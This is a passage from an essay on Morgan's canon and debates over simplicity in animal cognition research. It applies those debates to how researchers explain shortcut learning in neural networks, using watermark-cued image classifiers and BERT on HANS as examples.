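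Defenders of the presumption can reply that they intend it only as a guide to what to believe until someone has done the experiments, but a person with no evidence either way can also suspend judgment. The main reason for caution about an untested model is the harm that using it could do. A hospital has good reason to test whether a diagnostic classifier relies on a shortcut, even if it thinks this is unlikely, because the harm from a wrong diagnosis may far outweigh the effort of testing. This reason for testing requires only a small probability that the lower explanation is true, so it doesn't justify believing that explanation.

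### What Morgan's canon asks for

The philosophical debate over Morgan's canon turns on this difference between believing the lower explanation and merely not yet accepting the higher one. Fitzpatrick separates four versions of the canon:

| Version | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never explain animal behavior by mental states |
| Conservative | Accept the lowest explanation that fits the data |
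| Restraining | Don't accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available |
| Cautionary | Remember cases such as Clever Hans |

The record of solved cases is used to argue for the conservative version. Fitzpatrick objects that the usual worry about over-attribution doesn't support that version, because when the evidence doesn't favor either explanation, staying neutral is enough to avoid crediting an animal with too much. Accepting the lower explanation also raises the risk of crediting the animal with too little.

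Researchers have made that second mistake too. According to Fitzpatrick, many psychologists once assumed, without much direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behavior, because they were anxious to avoid anthropomorphism. A cue can even hide a capacity that an animal has. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* describes tests in which an experimenter put a reward in an opaque container and then hid the container in a new place. Dogs failed, and researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Years later, others proposed that the dogs may have been attending to the container, which was more conspicuous.

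The restraining version is milder, and Fitzpatrick suspects that many who endorse the conservative version really mean this one. He still rejects it, for two reasons. First, scientists can almost never rule out every alternative, so a strict reading would block higher explanations forever. Second, the demand to rule out alternatives applies only to higher explanations. The psychologist Karin-D'Arcy defended the canon in 2005 because it pressures researchers to design better experiments, but Fitzpatrick asks why only those who favor the higher explanation should feel that pressure.

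He proposes a symmetrical rule, which he has called evidentialism since 2008. Researchers should not endorse an explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives them a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. That evidence may include facts about the species as well as its behavior. Under this rule, researchers would have kept both explanations open for both horse classifiers until the watermark edits, and then favored a different one for each.

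*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* partially defends one-sided rules. It holds that the field benefits most when researchers with opposite biases compete, so individuals may follow their own hunches. On that view, some researchers may reasonably presume lower explanations, but only because others presume higher ones.

### What the lower explanation denies

A simple argument for the lower explanation comes from probability. Adding to a claim can't make it more probable, so "it reads the watermark" is at least as probable as "it reads the watermark and recognizes horses." Voudouris reports that the philosopher Starzak considers this the wrong comparison, because a skeptic who credits an animal with associative learning alone is also adding the claim that the animal lacks the higher capacity.

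Suppose there is a 60% chance that a classifier reads the watermark, and a 35% chance that it both reads the watermark and recognizes horses. Then there is a 25% chance that it reads the watermark but can't recognize horses. The first claim is the most probable, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier recognizes horses. The deflationary conclusion is the third claim, which is less probable than the second.

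The watermark edits, for instance, supported only the silent claim about the Fisher vector model, not the denial.

### Are lower processes more common?

Another defense of preferring lower explanations is that lower processes are common. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that simple forms of learning are known to be widespread among animals, so it makes sense to prefer them as explanations. The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar argument about metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states, which he expects to be rare because it is demanding.

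Fitzpatrick replies that the first argument may be circular. If researchers accept associative learning whenever it could explain the data, it will seem to be everywhere. Randy Gallistel has argued that traditional models of association can't explain even the standard conditioning experiments, and that models in which animals do richer information processing do better. Nobody yet knows how rare metacognition is, and a close relative of humans is more likely to have it than a distant one.

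Counts of machine shortcuts are less circular, because researchers changed the cue and observed the result, but they are subject to selection bias. Fitzpatrick allows that background knowledge can favor a lower explanation in a particular case, such as whether fruit flies, whose brains are tiny, have metacognition. The same reasoning applies to a network trained from scratch on 800 pictures, nearly all of which carry a watermark matching the answer. Presuming the lower explanation is reasonable there because of what we know about that network and its data, so the presumption doesn't extend to a model with different data or earlier training.

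Sober's work shows why appealing to parsimony can't replace this case-by-case reasoning. Counting evolutionary changes can favor attributing a higher capacity to chimpanzees even when Morgan's canon would rule it out, because a single mechanism inherited from an ancestor shared with humans requires fewer changes than two that evolved separately. According to Fitzpatrick, Sober thinks the only protection researchers need against such biases is "empiricism."

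### Morgan's own argument

Sober nevertheless thinks that Morgan had a better argument than most philosophers have recognized. Clatterbuck and Sober trace it to the assumptions that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage. If the lower faculty is enough for a behavior, a higher one would add no advantage, so the behavior gives no reason to think that the higher faculty evolved. Thomas quotes Morgan's conclusion that "we are logically bound not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" until there is good reason to. Clatterbuck and Sober call the argument good, but their main aim is to locate it in Morgan's wider theory rather than to defend it or the canon.

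The second assumption is roughly similar to gradient starvation, in which a model that has learned a sufficient cue gains little from further training on other features. But the comparison fails for pretrained models. BERT, for example, could probably already tell subjects from objects, but fine-tuning on MultiNLI did little to make it use that ability.

The first assumption is even weaker for machines. A network that recognizes horses by their shape may not be able to read copyright notices. Morgan's argument relies on each faculty having developed from a lower one, which need not be true of networks.

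### Associative explanations without a presumption

Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, defends lower explanations without preferring them by default. She uses cooperation in chimpanzees to argue that research on animal minds must avoid two mistakes. One is "association-blindness," the failure even to consider that associative learning might explain a complex behavior. She points out that such learning occurs in a wide range of species and circumstances and does much to shape complex human behavior. The other is "simple-mindedness," the assumption that an associative explanation beats a more cognitive one, which she traces to Morgan's canon. So Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, lists her with Fitzpatrick among the critics of using the canon to choose between explanations.

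People can make both mistakes with machines too. An example of the first would be taking BERT's score on argument comprehension at face value. An example of the second would be assuming that a model given the full input uses the same cue as a successful partial-input baseline.

### Finding rivals and choosing between them

Voudouris instead thinks that simplicity can help researchers think of explanations but should not help them choose one. He lists nine ways to define a simpler cognitive process, including by how common it is among animals, how early it evolved, how little energy it uses and how little experience it needs to produce the behavior. These definitions conflict, and none gives a good reason to think that the simpler explanation is more likely to be true.

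One of his examples concerns two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks. The researchers who reported this in 2020 concluded that the birds were using tools. Others soon suggested that a puffin might have been playing with a stick, or carrying it to a nest, and scratched itself by accident. These explanations are simpler in that birds are already known to play and build nests. But building a nest also takes some grasp of what materials are good for, so one could argue that tool use needs no new capacity either. Deciding which explanation is simpler would do little to settle what the birds were doing, but looking for simpler explanations produced several that researchers could test.

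Voudouris's other example is more exact. In a 1999 experiment, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places. The experimenters then fed them one of the two until they had had enough of it, and the jays searched mostly where they had hidden the other, even if someone had secretly removed it. Many researchers took such behavior as evidence that jays can relive past events. In 2023, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of it. Both contain a part that controls hunger and a part that links each food to its hiding place, but they differ in how the bird decides where to hide food:

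- One model stores a list of past visits, with the features of the place, the bird's hunger and whether it found food. It compares the present situation with these memories before hiding anything.
- The other keeps no such list. It strengthens the preference for a place after a successful visit and weakens it after a failed one.

Both models could explain the results of 28 experiments. Researchers who follow the conservative canon should already conclude that jays don't relive the past, while those who follow evidentialism should wait for an experiment where the models predict different results. The lower model was still worth building, since researchers had studied the jays' memory for about two decades before anyone published it.

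Voudouris also gives a reason why simpler explanations are easier to look for than more complex ones. Most measures of simplicity allow for a simplest possible explanation, such as a process that requires no learning, but not for a most complex one. A researcher therefore has a limited range to search below a given explanation and an unlimited range above it.

This account fits the study of shortcuts well. Researchers who ask for the simplest way to get an NLI answer right will naturally think of a model that doesn't see the premise, and of the overlap heuristics. But asking this can't reveal every cue. Researchers found the padding around the aeroplane pictures by using a program to sort attribution maps.

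### How psychologists use the canon

Much of the criticism assumes that psychologists apply the canon as a rule for choosing explanations. Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina tested such assumptions in a 2025 survey of 220 comparative psychologists. Voudouris reports that around half found the canon, the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, or both, useful for designing control experiments. That is closer to using simplicity to find rival explanations than to using it to choose among them. Contrary to what much of the literature suggests, the respondents didn't seem to think that the canon itself distinguishes association from cognition.

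*The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), an earlier survey of 210 researchers, found a similar pattern. Over 70% agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments, but many of those who added comments said that it has several meanings or warned against applying it blindly. Most of its defenders were defending a principle they associated with it, such as parsimony, rather than the canon itself. Respondents also often said that their studies had gone unpublished because the results were negative or inconclusive, or questioned a favored theory, so the published record in their field is selective too.

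*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial on the newer survey, concludes that scientists still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past. The flexibility is clear enough from the answers, but the comparison with the past is harder to support because nobody asked earlier generations the same questions.

### The comparison with people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics of neural networks often compare them with an idealized picture of human thought. One of the common criticisms he answers is that networks find tricks that earn a reward instead of learning real solutions. If people also rely on cues, a network's reliance on one doesn't show that it lacks what people have.

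People do rely on cues. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) ran what amounts to a cue-conflict test in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They asked people whether a conclusion followed from two premises, and varied whether the conclusion was believable. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This conclusion is believable but doesn't follow. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that people accepted.

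| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 89 | 56 |
| Does not follow | 71 | 10 |

If each kind of argument is equally common, the rule "people accept conclusions that follow" predicts 66% of the answers, and "people accept believable conclusions" predicts about 74%. The believability rule is the lower explanation and also fits better. But it is far from complete, since people accepted both believable and unbelievable conclusions more often when the conclusions followed from the premises. The participants were using both logic and believability, much as the car network used both the car and its surroundings.

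Buckner's point therefore counts against concluding from a single shortcut that a machine has no understanding, since the same reasoning would imply that the participants had no grasp of logic. It also means that machines and people should take the same test before anyone compares them. On HANS, that comparison did not favor BERT, since the crowd workers' mistakes didn't lean toward "entailment" as BERT's did.

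But when a machine succeeds by using a shortcut, the shortcut explains its success even if people have the same weakness. If a classifier calls a car a horse because of a watermark, the watermark explains that answer whether or not a person would make a similar mistake. Pfungst illustrated this when he took the horse's place. A questioner concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his hand until he saw the slight head movement that had been Hans's cue to stop. Pfungst could count, but he got his answers by watching the questioner.
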